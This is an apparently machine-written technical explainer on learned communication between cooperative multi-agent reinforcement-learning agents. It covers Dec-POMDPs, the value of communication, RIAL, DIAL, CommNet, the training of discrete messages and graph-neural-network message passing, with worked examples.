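# Learned communication between reinforcement-learning agents through graph neural networks, and what it gains in partially observable cooperative tasks

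## Why a team with partial views might need to communicate

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, several agents learn by trial and error to act in a shared environment. An agent may be a robot, a vehicle, a traffic signal or a character in a simulated game. In cooperative problems, all the agents work for one common reward, and each usually sees only part of what matters. For example, a warehouse robot's cameras cover its own aisle but not the next one. One response is learned communication, in which designers give the agents a channel and the agents learn during training what to send over it. Most often, the messages are vectors of numbers that a graph neural network (a network that combines information along the links of a graph) passes between neighbours. How much this can help depends on how much the team loses by not communicating, which can be defined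 exactly.

### Agents, policies and returns

At each time step an agent receives an observation, such as a camera image or a pair of coordinates, and picks an action. Its policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that turns what it has received so far into an action or into probabilities over actions. The environment then moves to a new state and yields a reward, a single number. The return is the sum of the rewards from some step onwards, with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1: r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on. A value function gives a policy's expected return from a given situation. Cuzin-Rambaud, Matignon and Morge (2026) point out in *A Survey of Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning with Graph Neural Network-Based Communication* that this matters because an action can bring a high immediate reward but a poor return in the long run.

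Policy gradient methods train the policy network directly. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Amato, 2024) describes the simplest of them, REINFORCE. The agent plays through an episode and records the return G that followed each action. The algorithm then shifts the network's weights in the direction that makes the action more probable, by an amount proportional to G, so actions followed by high returns become more common. Raw returns are noisy, since bad luck can follow a good action. Many methods therefore train a second network, the critic, to estimate the value of each situation. The weights then move in proportion to r + γV(next) − V(now), which is positive when a step turned out better than the critic's estimate. The critic is needed only during training, so a trained agent can act without it.

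### The standard model of a team

The usual formal model is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, a paper that dates from 2000, defined it as a generalisation of the single-agent case. Goldman and Zilberstein (2011), in *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*, illustrate it with two robots on a grid that must meet as soon as possible. Each robot knows its own coordinates but not the other's, and its moves sometimes fail. The model is a tuple ⟨I, S, {Aᵢ}, T, R, {Ωᵢ}, O, H, γ⟩:

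- I is the set of agents, here the two robots.
- S is the set of states, together with a probability distribution over starting states. A state contains everything about the world that bears on what happens next, here both robots' positions.
- Aᵢ is the set of actions open to agent i. A joint action **a** contains one action from each agent.
- T(s, **a**, s′) is the probability that joint action **a** in state s leads to state s′. The chance of a failed move enters here.
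- R(s, **a**) is the reward, one number for the whole team, such as a small penalty for every step before the robots meet.
- Ωᵢ is the set of observations that agent i can receive, here its own coordinates.
- O is the observation function, the probability of each combination of observations given the joint action and the state it led to.
- H is the horizon, the number of steps before the task ends.
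- γ is the discount factor, which can equal 1 when the horizon is finite.

A solution is a joint policy, which consists of one local policy for each agent. Each local policy maps the agent's own history of observations and actions to its next action. Nothing in the tuple lets one robot act on the other's coordinates. Amato notes that policies that use only the latest observation can be arbitrarily worse than policies with memory. A team without memory or communication is therefore a poor baseline.

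### What agents may share in training

Most current methods use centralised training, decentralised execution (CTDE). Training, typically in a simulator, may draw on information from all agents, but afterwards each agent acts only on the information that reaches it. Amato (2024), in *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution*, traces the idea to the theory of team decisions in the 1950s and remarks that nobody has formally defined it. In a common form, the critic receives every agent's observations, or even the true state, while each policy receives only its own agent's history. If the trained agents exchange no messages during execution, they are a silent team, however much information they shared in training. Cuzin-Rambaud and colleagues describe this sharing during training as a kind of implicit communication, distinct from messages that agents send each other.

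With parameter sharing, all agents run copies of one network. According to the same survey, this speeds up learning in games with a common reward but leaves less room for agents to develop different behaviour. The copies can still act differently because their inputs differ. *Revisiting Parameter Sharing in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) adds that a single network can represent a separate policy for every agent if each observation also indicates which agent it belongs to. But sharing weights doesn't give an agent its teammates' observations, so it can't replace a communication channel.

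Non-stationarity also complicates learning in a team. Each agent's teammates are part of its environment, so the environment keeps changing while they learn. An action that worked earlier may fail because a teammate now behaves differently.

### The value of communication and its ceiling

To add messages to the model, Pynadath and Tambe (2011), in *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem*, split each time step in two. Every agent first receives its observation and sends a message, then reads its teammates' messages and acts. The value of communication is the best expected return of a team with messages minus the best expected return of a silent team in the same task:

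value of communication = V\*(messages) − V\*(silent)

If sending messages carries no penalty, this difference cannot be negative, because a team can always ignore them. A trained team may still do worse with a channel than without one, since training does not always find the best policy. Experiments therefore only estimate the difference, which is defined by the best attainable performance.

Now imagine a team whose members all receive everybody's observations at every step, and write V\*(pooled) for its best return. No protocol can beat it, and the proof is a simulation. Take any protocol, however clever, together with any rule for acting on the messages. Members of the pooled team have all the observations and know the protocol, so each can work out which messages the others would have sent, and then take the action that the rule prescribes. The pooled team copies the talking team move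 for move and earns at least as much. Pynadath and Tambe prove the point for messages that are free, instant and free of noise: sending one's whole observation is then at least as good as any other way of communicating. It follows that

0 ≤ value of communication ≤ V\*(pooled) − V\*(silent)

Delay, noise or a price on messages can lower what the talking team earns, but they leave the ceiling where it is.

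Messages cannot help when every agent already sees the full state, when no agent observes anything, or when the task splits into separate single-agent problems whose rewards add up. Agents may also learn about each other without messages. In one variant of the meeting task, Goldman and Zilberstein suppose that some grid cells can hold only one robot, so a robot in such a cell knows that the other is elsewhere. An agent can also signal through actions that a teammate observes, and any benefit from this indirect communication counts toward the team's performance without messages.

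### Two coins

A small game illustrates the definition. Two agents each see the result of a private fair coin flip, 0 or 1, and each must name the exclusive-or of the two results, which is 0 if they match and 1 if they differ. The team scores 1 if both agents answer correctly and 0 otherwise.

An agent's own coin gives it no information about the answer, because the other coin is equally likely to match it or differ. Without communication, each agent is therefore right half the time whatever it does, so both are right at most half the time. They reach this limit if both always name 0, because they are then either both right or both wrong.

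If agent 1 sends the value of its coin to agent 2, agent 2 can compute the answer with certainty, but agent 1 is still right only half the time, so the team's best score stays at 1/2. If each agent sends the other one bit, both know the answer and the score is 1, the same as for a team with pooled observations. Two-way communication therefore adds 1/2 to the score, which closes the entire gap between no communication and pooled observations.

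How much a message helps depends on what the rest of the team knows. If agent 1 sends its coin and agent 2 sends nothing, the team's best score does not change. If agent 2 also sends its coin, agent 1's message adds 1/2 to the best score. It would also add 1/2 without a message from agent 2 if agent 1 could see both coins from the start. The message has the same length and reveals the same amount about agent 1's coin in all these cases. Its value also depends on the reward. If the team scored half a point for each correct agent, the one-way message would raise the best score from 1/2 to 3/4.

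Even in a game this small, comparing a messaging team with a weak silent team can overstate the benefit of communication. If each agent in a silent team names its own coin, agent 1 is right only when agent 2's coin shows 0, and agent 2 is right only when agent 1's coin shows 0, so the team scores 1/4. A team with one-way messaging scores 1/2, and an experimenter who compared the two would attribute the improvement to the channel, although a silent team that always names 0 also scores 1/2. A critic that sees both coins during training may help a silent team find this better policy, but it cannot raise the team's score above 1/2, because each agent still sees only one coin at execution.

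*Multi-Agent Decision-Focused Learning via Value-Aware Sequential Communication* (2026) gives a lower bound on the return a team loses by not communicating. The bound starts from how uncertain each agent is about its part of the team's best action, given its local information. Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, converts that uncertainty into a minimum rate of wrong actions, and the difference in expected return between right and wrong actions converts the error rate into lost return. The bound is loose when agents have few options. This form of Fano's inequality subtracts one bit from each agent's uncertainty, which is exactly one bit in the coin game, so the bound there is zero although the true loss is 1/2.

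### How hard it is to find the best team

Silent teams are also much harder to plan for. Bernstein and colleagues studied the problem of deciding, from a complete description of a task, whether some joint policy earns at least a given expected return within a finite horizon. They showed that this problem is NEXP-complete for two or more agents, which means it is among the hardest problems that a machine could solve in exponential time if it could guess a solution and check it. It has been proved that no algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time. Bernstein and colleagues expected the worst cases to need doubly exponential time.

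Their proof turns a tiling puzzle into a team task. The environment picks two positions on a huge grid and shows one to each agent. Each agent names a tile for its position, and the team avoids a penalty only if the two tiles could belong to one valid tiling. Neither agent knows the other's position, so to avoid the penalty for every pair of positions, they must agree in advance on one valid tiling of the entire grid. If they could tell each other their positions, they would only need to choose two tiles that fit together.

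Amato illustrates the difficulty by counting policies. With two actions and two observations, an agent has 7 possible observation histories over three steps and 2⁷ = 128 deterministic policies, so a pair of agents has 16,384 joint policies. Over five steps the pair has 2⁶², or more than four quintillion. These counts don't explain why a lack of communication makes the problem hard, because a pair that pools its observations and chooses actions jointly has even more policies, about 4.4 trillion over three steps, yet its problem is easier in the worst case.

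In a team that pools its observations, every agent has the same history and so the same belief state, a probability distribution over the possible states of the world. A planner can work backwards from the last step and choose the best joint action for each history separately. In a silent team, the best action for agent 1 depends on what agent 2 would do after each thing it might have seen, so the planner has to choose the parts of the plan together. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) attributes the jump in complexity to the lack of a common belief state.

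Pynadath and Tambe show that free and complete communication removes that added difficulty by reducing the team problem to a single-agent one, a partially observable Markov decision process in which one agent receives all the observations and chooses all the actions. This problem is PSPACE-complete, so it can be solved with a polynomial amount of memory, though the known exact methods take exponential time. If the pooled observations also determine the state, the problem becomes P-complete and can be solved in polynomial time, as Goldman and Zilberstein also conclude. The table gives Pynadath and Tambe's results for finite horizons.

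| | Each agent sees the state | Pooled observations fix the state | Pooled observations leave doubt | No observations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No messages | P | NEXP | NEXP | NP |
| Messages that may cost something | P | NEXP | NEXP | NP |
| Free messages | P | P | PSPACE | NP |

The middle row is discouraging for engineers, because real channels use bandwidth, energy or time. When sending messages carries a penalty, the team must also decide when to send them. In the worst case, the penalty is so large that silence is best, which brings back the original problem. Penalties also affect what agents should send. Goldman and Zilberstein prove that exchanging plain observations is optimal when all messages carry the same penalty and the pooled observations determine the state. If shorter messages carry a smaller penalty, a robot may do better to send one coordinate, or its distance from an agreed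 landmark.

These results all concern exact solutions in the worst case. They do not predict how well a given team will perform in training, because reinforcement learning is used to find good policies that need not be provably optimal.

*Partially Observable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Information Sharing* (Liu and Zhang, 2023) gives conditions under which learning comes with guarantees. It divides what each agent knows into a common part, which all agents hold, and a private part. In one of its examples, the agents share everything one step late. It also requires the joint observations to be informative, meaning that different beliefs about the state must lead to noticeably different distributions of observations. A sensor that reports the true state with some fixed probability, and a random state otherwise, meets this requirement. When agents share information in one of several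 standard patterns and their joint observations are informative, an algorithm can learn an approximate equilibrium in quasi-polynomial time, which is slower than polynomial but far faster than exponential. With only one of these conditions, the problem is PSPACE-hard.

An equilibrium is a joint policy that no agent can improve by changing only its own part, and it may fall well short of the best the team can do. In the silent coin game, two agents who each name their own coin are in equilibrium because the score stays at 1/4 whatever one of them switches to, though together they could reach 1/2. Liu and Zhang need further assumptions to guarantee the team optimum, because the joint choice at each planning step is NP-hard even with two agents. One sufficient set of assumptions is that only one agent at a time influences the state, the other agents' actions are not shared, and rewards add up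 across agents. When agents share everything one step late, the guarantee instead requires the state to split into local parts, one for each agent, with separate dynamics, observations and rewards.

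## How agents learn a protocol that nobody designed

A designer could solve the coin game by telling each agent to send its coin and compute the exclusive-or. Agents that learn a protocol start with messages that mean nothing. They have to discover what to send and how to react to what they receive, usually with only the team's reward to guide them.

### The joint exploration problem

Agents are rewarded for communicating only when the sender sends a useful message and the receiver interprets it correctly and acts on it. Random exploration seldom produces both at once, so these rewards are sparse, as Foerster, Assael and colleagues (2016) point out in *Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. If a sender tries a good message and the receiver misreads it, the poor reward discourages the sender from trying it again. The receiver also has nothing to learn from messages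 until they are useful.

Training can also get permanently stuck. Eccles, Bachrach and colleagues (2019), in *Biases for Emergent Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, describe an equilibrium in which the speaker sends random symbols and the listener ignores them. Making the symbols slightly informative may not be enough to break it. Suppose that, without messages, one action is right 70% of the time and the other 30%. If a message shifts the first figure to 65% or 75%, the same action is still best, so the listener should still ignore the message. Many training methods also give agents a bonus for random behaviour, to encourage exploration. This bonus makes the problem worse when it applies to messages, because it pushes the speaker towards noise.

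Eccles and colleagues tested this with a one-step task. A speaker sees an image of a handwritten digit and sends one of 20 symbols. A listener sees another digit and must name the sum of the two. When the agents were trained independently with REINFORCE, they did not learn to use the channel in any of 50 runs. The final reward was 0.1, which a listener earns by guessing the speaker's digit.

### RIAL: messages as actions

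Reinforced inter-agent learning (RIAL), one of two methods that Foerster and colleagues proposed, treats a message as one more action. It uses Q-learning, in which a network estimates Q(o, u), the return an agent can expect if it takes action u after observation o and then acts as well as it can. After each step, training moves the estimate towards r + γ max Q(next), the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but sometimes takes a random one (5% of the time in their experiments).

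A RIAL agent's network has one set of outputs for actions in the environment and another for messages. With 4 actions and 8 messages, it needs 12 outputs instead of one for each of the 32 combinations. Teammates receive the message at the next step. The network is recurrent, so it carries a vector from one step to the next as a memory of what the agent has seen and done. Foerster and colleagues switched off experience replay, a standard technique that trains on stored past experience, because a record of how teammates reacted to a message goes out of date as they learn.

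In RIAL, an agent estimates a message's value from the team's later rewards, which can cancel out early in training. Foerster and colleagues show why with a game much like the coin game. Agent 1 sees a random bit s₁ and sends one bit. Agent 2 sees its own random bit s₂ and picks a₂, which is 0 or 1. The team earns (−1)^(s₁+s₂+a₂), which is +1 if a₂ equals the exclusive-or of s₁ and s₂ and −1 otherwise. While agent 2 acts at random, +1 and −1 follow each message equally often, whatever s₁ is. Both messages therefore have an estimated value of zero, and agent 1 has no reason to prefer either.

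### DIAL: messages as connections

The other method, differentiable inter-agent learning (DIAL), gives the sender more detailed feedback. Neural networks learn by backpropagation, which works backwards from an error to find how it would change with each weight. During training, DIAL replaces the discrete message with a real number m that runs straight from the sender's network into the receiver's. Backpropagation can then carry the receiver's Q-learning error through the message to the sender's weights θ:

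∂(receiver's error)/∂θ = ∂(receiver's error)/∂m × ∂m/∂θ

The sender learns to send messages that make the receiver's estimates of return more accurate, which lets the receiver choose better actions. Because gradients also pass through later messages, a sender can learn from rewards that arrive many steps afterwards.

In the game above, this signal need not cancel. Suppose agent 2's untrained network happens to estimate the return as +0.01m when s₂ + a₂ is even and −0.01m when it is odd. If s₁ is 0, the true rewards are +1 and −1, so a larger m would improve both estimates. If s₁ is 1, the rewards swap, so a smaller m would improve both. Training therefore pushes agent 1's messages for the two bits apart, and agent 2 can soon start learning to use the difference.

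The task may still allow only discrete messages at execution. DIAL handles this with a discretise/regularise unit (DRU) between sender and receiver, which computes the delivered message m̂ in two different ways:

- In training, m̂ = Logistic(N(m, σ)).
- At execution, m̂ = 1 if m > 0, and 0 otherwise.

N(m, σ) is a random draw from a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation σ. The logistic function, 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), maps any number to a value between 0 and 1.

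Without the noise, a sender could encode many distinctions in one real number, and rounding to a single bit would destroy them. Noise makes fine distinctions unreliable during training too. With σ = 2, an output of m = 0 can arrive as anything from about 0.12 to 0.88 within one standard deviation, while m = 10 arrives as more than 0.999 over the same spread. Only outputs far from zero arrive reliably, and rounding hardly changes those. Foerster and colleagues calculate that for σ above 2 the receiver can reliably distinguish only two values, or one bit. In their experiments, outputs clustered around the centre when trained without noise and split into two groups when trained with it.

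A task needs more noise during training when agents could gain more by putting extra information into a message than its discrete form can carry. In another of the experiments, two agents each saw an image of a digit, exchanged one bit per step and earned reward for naming each other's digit. Identifying one of ten digits takes four bits. With light noise (σ = 0.5) and one bit to exchange, the team kept only about 70% of its training performance once its messages became discrete. With four bits, it lost none, because the extra precision was no longer useful. DIAL reached the best possible score in the four-bit version, while RIAL failed to learn it.

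### The switch riddle

Foerster and colleagues also compared the two methods on a well-known riddle. Several prisoners sit in separate cells. Each day the warden picks one at random, with repeats allowed, and takes that prisoner to a room with a light switch. The visitor may flip the switch, whose position serves as a one-bit message to the next visitor, and may announce that every prisoner has now been in the room. The team earns 1 if the announcement is true, −1 if it is false and 0 if nobody makes one in time. With n prisoners the game lasts at most 4n − 6 days, so three prisoners have 6 days and four have 10.

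Prisoners who don't use the switch can still announce on the last day. Three prisoners have all visited within 6 days with probability 20/27, so this rule has an expected reward of 20/27 − 7/27 = 13/27, or about 0.48. A team that always knew who had visited would never announce wrongly, and its expected reward would be 20/27, or about 0.74. With four prisoners, the expected rewards are 0.56 and 0.78. The switch can therefore add at most 0.26 with three prisoners and 0.22 with four. Finding a protocol that adds anything is hard, because each prisoner in the four-prisoner game has 4^88,572 possible policies.

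With three prisoners, RIAL and DIAL both found an optimal policy within 5,000 episodes, with or without parameter sharing, and clearly beat a team that shared parameters but could not communicate. DIAL with parameter sharing was the fastest. In the protocol it learned, the switch shows from day two onwards whether one or two prisoners have visited. A prisoner who finds it in the "two" position on a first visit must be the third, and announces that all three have visited.

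With four prisoners, DIAL with parameter sharing did best. DIAL without sharing performed about as well as RIAL with sharing. RIAL without sharing did no better than the silent team, because its four separate networks had to settle on one meaning for the switch by trial and error and failed. The DIAL and RIAL teams all had the same one-bit switch at execution, so the differences between them come from training.

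A forerunner of RIAL had already shown that the switch mattered. In *Learning to Communicate to Solve Riddles with Deep Distributed Recurrent Q-Networks*, Foerster, Assael and colleagues (2016) trained one team of three prisoners with a working switch and another with a disabled one. The teams' scores separated after about 3,500 episodes, and only the team with the working switch beat the last-day rule. With four prisoners, most runs approached 90% of the fully informed team's score, but some barely improved on the 72% that the last-day rule earns.

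### CommNet and the lever game

Sukhbaatar, Szlam and Fergus (2016), in *Learning Multiagent Communication with Backpropagation*, let the agents exchange continuous vectors at execution as well as in training. In their system, CommNet, an encoder first turns agent j's observation into a vector hⱼ⁰. The network then repeats two updates, where J is the number of agents and i counts the repetitions:

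hⱼⁱ⁺¹ = fⁱ(hⱼⁱ, cⱼⁱ)

cⱼⁱ⁺¹ = (1/(J − 1)) Σ hₖⁱ⁺¹, summed over all agents k other than j

CommNet repeats two steps. In the first, agent j uses a function fⁱ to compute a new vector from its current one and the message cⱼⁱ it has received, where i counts the repetitions from zero and the initial message cⱼ⁰ is zero. In the second, it receives the average of the other agents' new vectors as its next message. After the last repetition, a decoder turns agent j's vector into probabilities over its actions. All agents use the same functions fⁱ, and because each message is an average, the number of agents can change and their order does not matter. If each agent averages only over those within range, CommNet becomes a network on a graph whose links change as the agents move.

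CommNet's agents still take discrete actions, so the network learns from reward by a policy gradient, but gradients can be backpropagated through everything between the observations and the action probabilities, including the messages. Sukhbaatar and colleagues compared CommNet with a version whose agents send discrete symbols and learn to choose them as actions, as in RIAL. At a simulated traffic junction, with simple feed-forward modules, the discrete version failed in 15.8% of episodes and CommNet in 2.2%.

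The simplest test of CommNet is a lever game. Each round draws 5 agents at random from a pool of 500. Each agent sees only its own identity number and must pull one of 5 levers, and the score is the number of different levers pulled, divided by 5. If the agents share their numbers, each can pull the lever that matches its rank among the five. Supervised training gives the agents this solution as the correct answer. CommNet scored 0.99 with supervision and 0.94 when it learned from reward alone. Independent agents, which used the same architecture with messages set to zero, scored 0.59 under both kinds of training.

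That silent baseline is worse than chance. If five agents choose levers uniformly at random, each lever stays untouched with probability (4/5)⁵, so the expected score is

1 − (4/5)⁵ = 0.67

The trained silent team scored below a team that never touches one lever and picks at random among the other four, which would average 0.61. The best strategy for a silent team is to assign 100 agents to each lever in advance, which yields 0.674, barely more than chance. CommNet trained by reinforcement beats that score by 0.27, whereas the published comparison suggests a gain of 0.35. Messages clearly help in this game, but the weak baseline makes their benefit look nearly a third larger than it is. The further 0.05 that supervision adds comes from better training, because both CommNet teams have the same channel.

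### Training messages made of bits

Continuous vectors are easy to train but take a lot of bandwidth to send, and digital channels carry bits. Rounding a number to a bit blocks backpropagation because a small change in the number almost never changes the bit, so the gradient is almost always zero. Later systems work around this in several ways.

The straight-through estimator rounds the message before it reaches the receiver, then computes the gradient as if no rounding had taken place. The receiver therefore gets actual bits from the start of training, but the gradient is biased because the network's actual computation included the rounding.

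When a sender must choose one of k symbols, many systems use the Gumbel-softmax, which Jang, Gu and Poole (2016), in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax*, introduced. Let πᵢ be the probability that the sender gives to symbol i. Add to each log πᵢ a random number gᵢ = −log(−log uᵢ), where uᵢ is uniform between 0 and 1. The symbol with the largest total is then an exact random draw from the sender's probabilities. Picking the largest has no useful gradient, so the method replaces it with a smooth version:

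yᵢ = exp((log πᵢ + gᵢ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp((log πⱼ + gⱼ)/τ)

At a low temperature τ, the vector y is almost 1 for one symbol and 0 for the rest, but its gradients vary widely from sample to sample. A high temperature gives steadier gradients but makes y a mix of several symbols. Jang and colleagues start with a high τ and lower it during training. Their straight-through version sends a single discrete symbol in the forward pass and uses the smooth formula only to compute the gradient.

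Havrylov and Titov (2017), in *Emergence of Language with Multi-agent Games*, showed why the receiver should see discrete symbols during training. Their sender described a photograph in up to 14 symbols from a vocabulary of 10,000, and the receiver had to pick it out from 127 others. When the agents trained on smooth messages and then switched to discrete ones, their success rate fell by up to 20%. The straight-through version avoided this mismatch by using discrete symbols in training too. REINFORCE usually needed about five times as many updates as the straight-through version, although it did better when messages were a single symbol long. *EGG* (2019), a software toolkit for such games, also offers a compromise that trains the receiver by backpropagation and the sender by REINFORCE.

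In the photograph game, the receiver learns from a known correct answer. Vanneste, Vanneste and colleagues (2023), in *An In-Depth Analysis of Discretization Methods for Communication Learning using Backpropagation*, compared the methods on tasks in which agents learn from reward, and added a hybrid, ST-DRU. It applies the DRU's noise and then rounds the message even in training, but takes the gradient from the smooth formula. The table gives average scores over five runs on three of their tasks:

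- In number matching, five agents each receive a number from 0 to 255 and must say whether all the numbers are equal. The maximum is 5.
- In the task with bit errors, ten agents do the same with the numbers 0 and 1, but half the time the channel flips a random bit of a message. The maximum is 10, and guessing earns 5.
- In the landmark task, one speaker directs several listeners to a landmark that only it can identify. Listeners can reach about −30 without messages.

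| Method | Number matching | With bit errors | Landmark, several listeners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight-through | 4.97 | 5.14 | −26.8 |
| DRU | 4.60 | 9.90 | −29.3 |
| ST-DRU | 4.67 | 9.91 | −19.5 |
| Gumbel-softmax | 4.59 | 9.89 | −19.6 |
| Straight-through Gumbel-softmax | 4.76 | 9.84 | −26.8 |

On number matching, the plain straight-through method came close to the maximum after about 5,000 training iterations, while the others began to improve only after 15,000, once their outputs were large enough to overcome the noise. When messages had bit errors, the plain method learned to send the same message for both numbers. Vanneste and colleagues suspect that noise helps agents explore possible protocols, which the plain method cannot do. They recommend ST-DRU, the only method that did not fail on any of their tasks. Some of the landmark averages combine very different results, because several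 methods nearly solved the task in some runs and failed completely in others.

Another approach avoids the biased gradient, and *Learning what to say and how precisely* (Kapoor, Bhisikar et al., 2025) extends it to signals of any size. The sender and receiver generate the same random number ε from synchronised generators. The sender adds ε to its signal z and transmits only the index of the width-δ interval that contains the sum. The receiver takes the middle of that interval and subtracts ε. For instance, if δ = 0.25, z = 0.30 and ε = 0.10, the sum is 0.40, which lies in the interval from 0.25 to 0.50. The middle of that interval is 0.375, so the receiver recovers 0.375 − 0.10 = 0.275. Over many draws of ε, the result behaves exactly like z plus independent noise. Its derivative with respect to z is therefore 1, and gradients pass through the discrete channel without bias.

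### What gradients between agents assume

Sending gradients from receiver to sender requires a precise derivative for every message. In practice, one program usually runs all the agents' networks and has access to all their weights and internal values. Sukhbaatar and colleagues describe their agents as parts of one large network, and Eccles and colleagues object that this effectively models several agents as a single entity. Foerster and colleagues accept that not every problem allows such centralized training, but argue that many do, such as training a group of robots in a simulator. It isn't available to robots that must keep learning over a narrow radio link, or to vehicles from rival manufacturers that refuse to share their networks' internals.

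Recent systems still train centrally. *Learning Efficient Communication Protocols for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) optimises the agents' policies and their protocol together, using a central critic. *Learning Multi-Agent Communication Protocol* (2026) also has a centralised training stage, in which agents exchange several rounds of messages before each action.

In *From Grunts to Lexicons* (2025), agents learn to communicate without shared parameters or a central critic, and each agent learns its messages as actions. Such training may need help to get started. Eccles and colleagues added two terms to the training objective. One rewards the speaker for sending different symbols in different situations, and the other rewards the listener for acting differently when it receives messages than when its message input is blank. In the digit-sum task, no run learned to communicate without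 these terms, but 98% of runs succeeded with the speaker's term alone, 88% with the listener's alone, and all 50 with both.

Eccles and colleagues found a smaller improvement in Treasure Hunt, a game in which one agent can easily find treasure in a set of tunnels but only the other can reach it. They counted a run as successful if it scored above 13, the highest final reward in 50 runs without communication. The share of successful runs rose from 28% to 94% with both terms. But many teams learned only a crude protocol, in which the first agent reported on just one of the four tunnels and left its partner to search the rest.

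## How messages travel over a graph of agents

Agents can learn what to send through backpropagation, but a team also needs rules for where messages go and how a receiver merges them. Most current systems treat the team as a graph. Each agent is a node, and an edge joins two agents that can exchange messages, for example because they are within radio range. The edges can change at every time step as the agents move, and in some systems the agents also learn which edges to use.

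### The message-passing update

Gilmer, Schoenholz and colleagues (2017), in *Neural Message Passing for Quantum Chemistry*, wrote down the general form of a graph neural network while predicting the properties of molecules, where the nodes are atoms and the edges are chemical bonds. They showed that at least eight earlier networks were versions of it. Let hᵢᵏ be the vector that node i holds after k rounds. One more round computes

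mᵢᵏ⁺¹ = Σ M(hᵢᵏ, hⱼᵏ, eᵢⱼ), summed over the neighbours j of node i

hᵢᵏ⁺¹ = U(hᵢᵏ, mᵢᵏ⁺¹)

Here eᵢⱼ holds information about the edge, such as the distance between two robots. M builds a message and U updates the node's vector. Both are usually small neural networks, and every node uses the same ones. Some systems replace the sum with an average or a maximum.

Graph convolution fixes the weight of each message by counting neighbours:

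hᵢᵏ⁺¹ = ReLU(W Σ hⱼᵏ/√(dᵢdⱼ))

The sum covers node i and its neighbours, dᵢ is the number of terms in it, W is a matrix of learned weights, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Dividing by the square root stops well-connected nodes from dominating.

Graph attention lets the weights depend on the vectors themselves. In one common form, agent i computes a score sᵢⱼ = τ(Ahᵢ)·(Bhⱼ) for itself and each neighbour, where A and B are learned matrices and τ is a fixed scale. It turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, then adds up the incoming vectors after multiplying them by another learned matrix C:

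αᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ)/Σₗ exp(sᵢₗ)

mᵢ = Σ αᵢⱼChⱼ

The receiver can do all of this itself, so a sender can broadcast the same vector to every receiver without knowing which agents they are.

CommNet is the case where every agent is a neighbour of every other and the messages are averaged. With J agents, M is hⱼ/(J − 1) and U is CommNet's function f. One round of messages reaches the whole team, but each agent receives only the average and cannot tell who contributed what.

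During one time step, a team with K rounds of communication does the following:

1. Each agent's encoder turns its observation, and any memory it keeps, into a vector hᵢ⁰.
2. Each agent sends its vector to its neighbours.
3. Each agent combines the vectors it receives and updates its own.
4. The agents repeat the sending and combining until they have done K rounds.
5. Each agent's policy turns its final vector hᵢᴷ into an action.

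### Why the team can change size

A network that takes all observations as one long input needs a fixed number of agents in a fixed order. Like CommNet, message passing in general avoids both restrictions by using the same weights for every agent and combining messages with a sum, average or maximum, which ignores their order. Renumbering the agents therefore reorders the outputs in the same way without changing any agent's output.

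In the simplest version of CommNet, each round uses one block of weights for an agent's own vector and another for the average it receives. With vectors of length 50, this takes 2 × 50² = 5,000 weights for a team of any size. A fully connected layer for ten such agents would need 500² = 250,000 weights and could not accept an eleventh agent. Some communication systems instead feed messages one after another into a recurrent network, so the result depends on the order of the messages.

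The network can run with a new team size, but it may not perform well. Summed messages grow with the number of neighbours, so the policy may receive larger values than it did in training. An average stays on the same scale but doesn't show how many agents contributed.

### Four agents in a line

Suppose four agents stand in a line, and each can talk only to the agents next to it. Only agent 4 sees the target, so its starting feature is 1 and the others' are 0. In each round, every agent replaces its feature with the average of its own and its neighbours' features.

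| After round | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Agent 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 0 | 1/9 | 5/18 | 5/12 |
| 3 | 1/18 | 7/54 | 29/108 | 25/72 |

Information travels one hop per round, so after two rounds nothing that agent 4 saw can affect agent 1, regardless of training. After three rounds it can, but the signal is scaled down to 1/18, the product of the weights that agent 1 gives agent 2 (1/2), agent 2 gives agent 3 (1/3), and agent 3 gives agent 4 (1/3). In a line of ten agents, a signal from one end would reach the other after nine rounds, scaled down to 1/13,122.

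If agents take the maximum instead of the average, the features become 0, 0, 1, 1 after one round and 0, 1, 1, 1 after two, and agent 1's feature reaches 1 after three. However, the maximum doesn't show how many targets have been seen, because agent 1 would also end up with 1 if agents 3 and 4 had each seen a different target.

A diluted signal can sometimes be recovered. With exact arithmetic and nothing else in the message, agent 1 could restore it by multiplying by 18, and learned weights can also amplify a signal between rounds. In practice, a small number is easily lost among rounding errors, noise and other agents' contributions. Attention can limit the loss by giving most of the weight to the neighbour with the relevant information, if training has taught the agents to recognise it.

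With more rounds of averaging, all four numbers approach 1/5, so the agents can no longer tell from them who is near the target. This convergence is called over-smoothing. Designers often counter it by having each agent keep its original vector alongside the updated one.

Each round also takes time. If a radio takes 20 milliseconds per round, three rounds delay every action by 60 milliseconds. Agents can instead act after every round and carry their vectors into the next time step, as in CommNet's recurrent version. This avoids waiting for all three rounds, but agent 1 learns about the target three steps late, and the target may have moved by then.

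### More layers do not always mean more reach

In the example, agents send updated vectors in every round. Cuzin-Rambaud and colleagues distinguish this multi-round exchange from systems whose agents exchange messages once and then each run several layers of a graph neural network on their own. In these systems, each agent builds a small graph from the messages it received and updates every node in it, including its neighbours' nodes. Its vector for a neighbour may differ from the one the neighbour computes for itself, because the two have received different messages. Multi-round exchange gives the team more consistent vectors but requires more messages.

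The number of layers therefore doesn't reliably indicate how far information travels. MAGEC, a system for robots that patrol a network of places, runs ten layers after a single exchange. If the four agents in the line did the same with their raw observations, agent 1 would receive only agent 2's 0 and could not determine the target, however much it computed locally.

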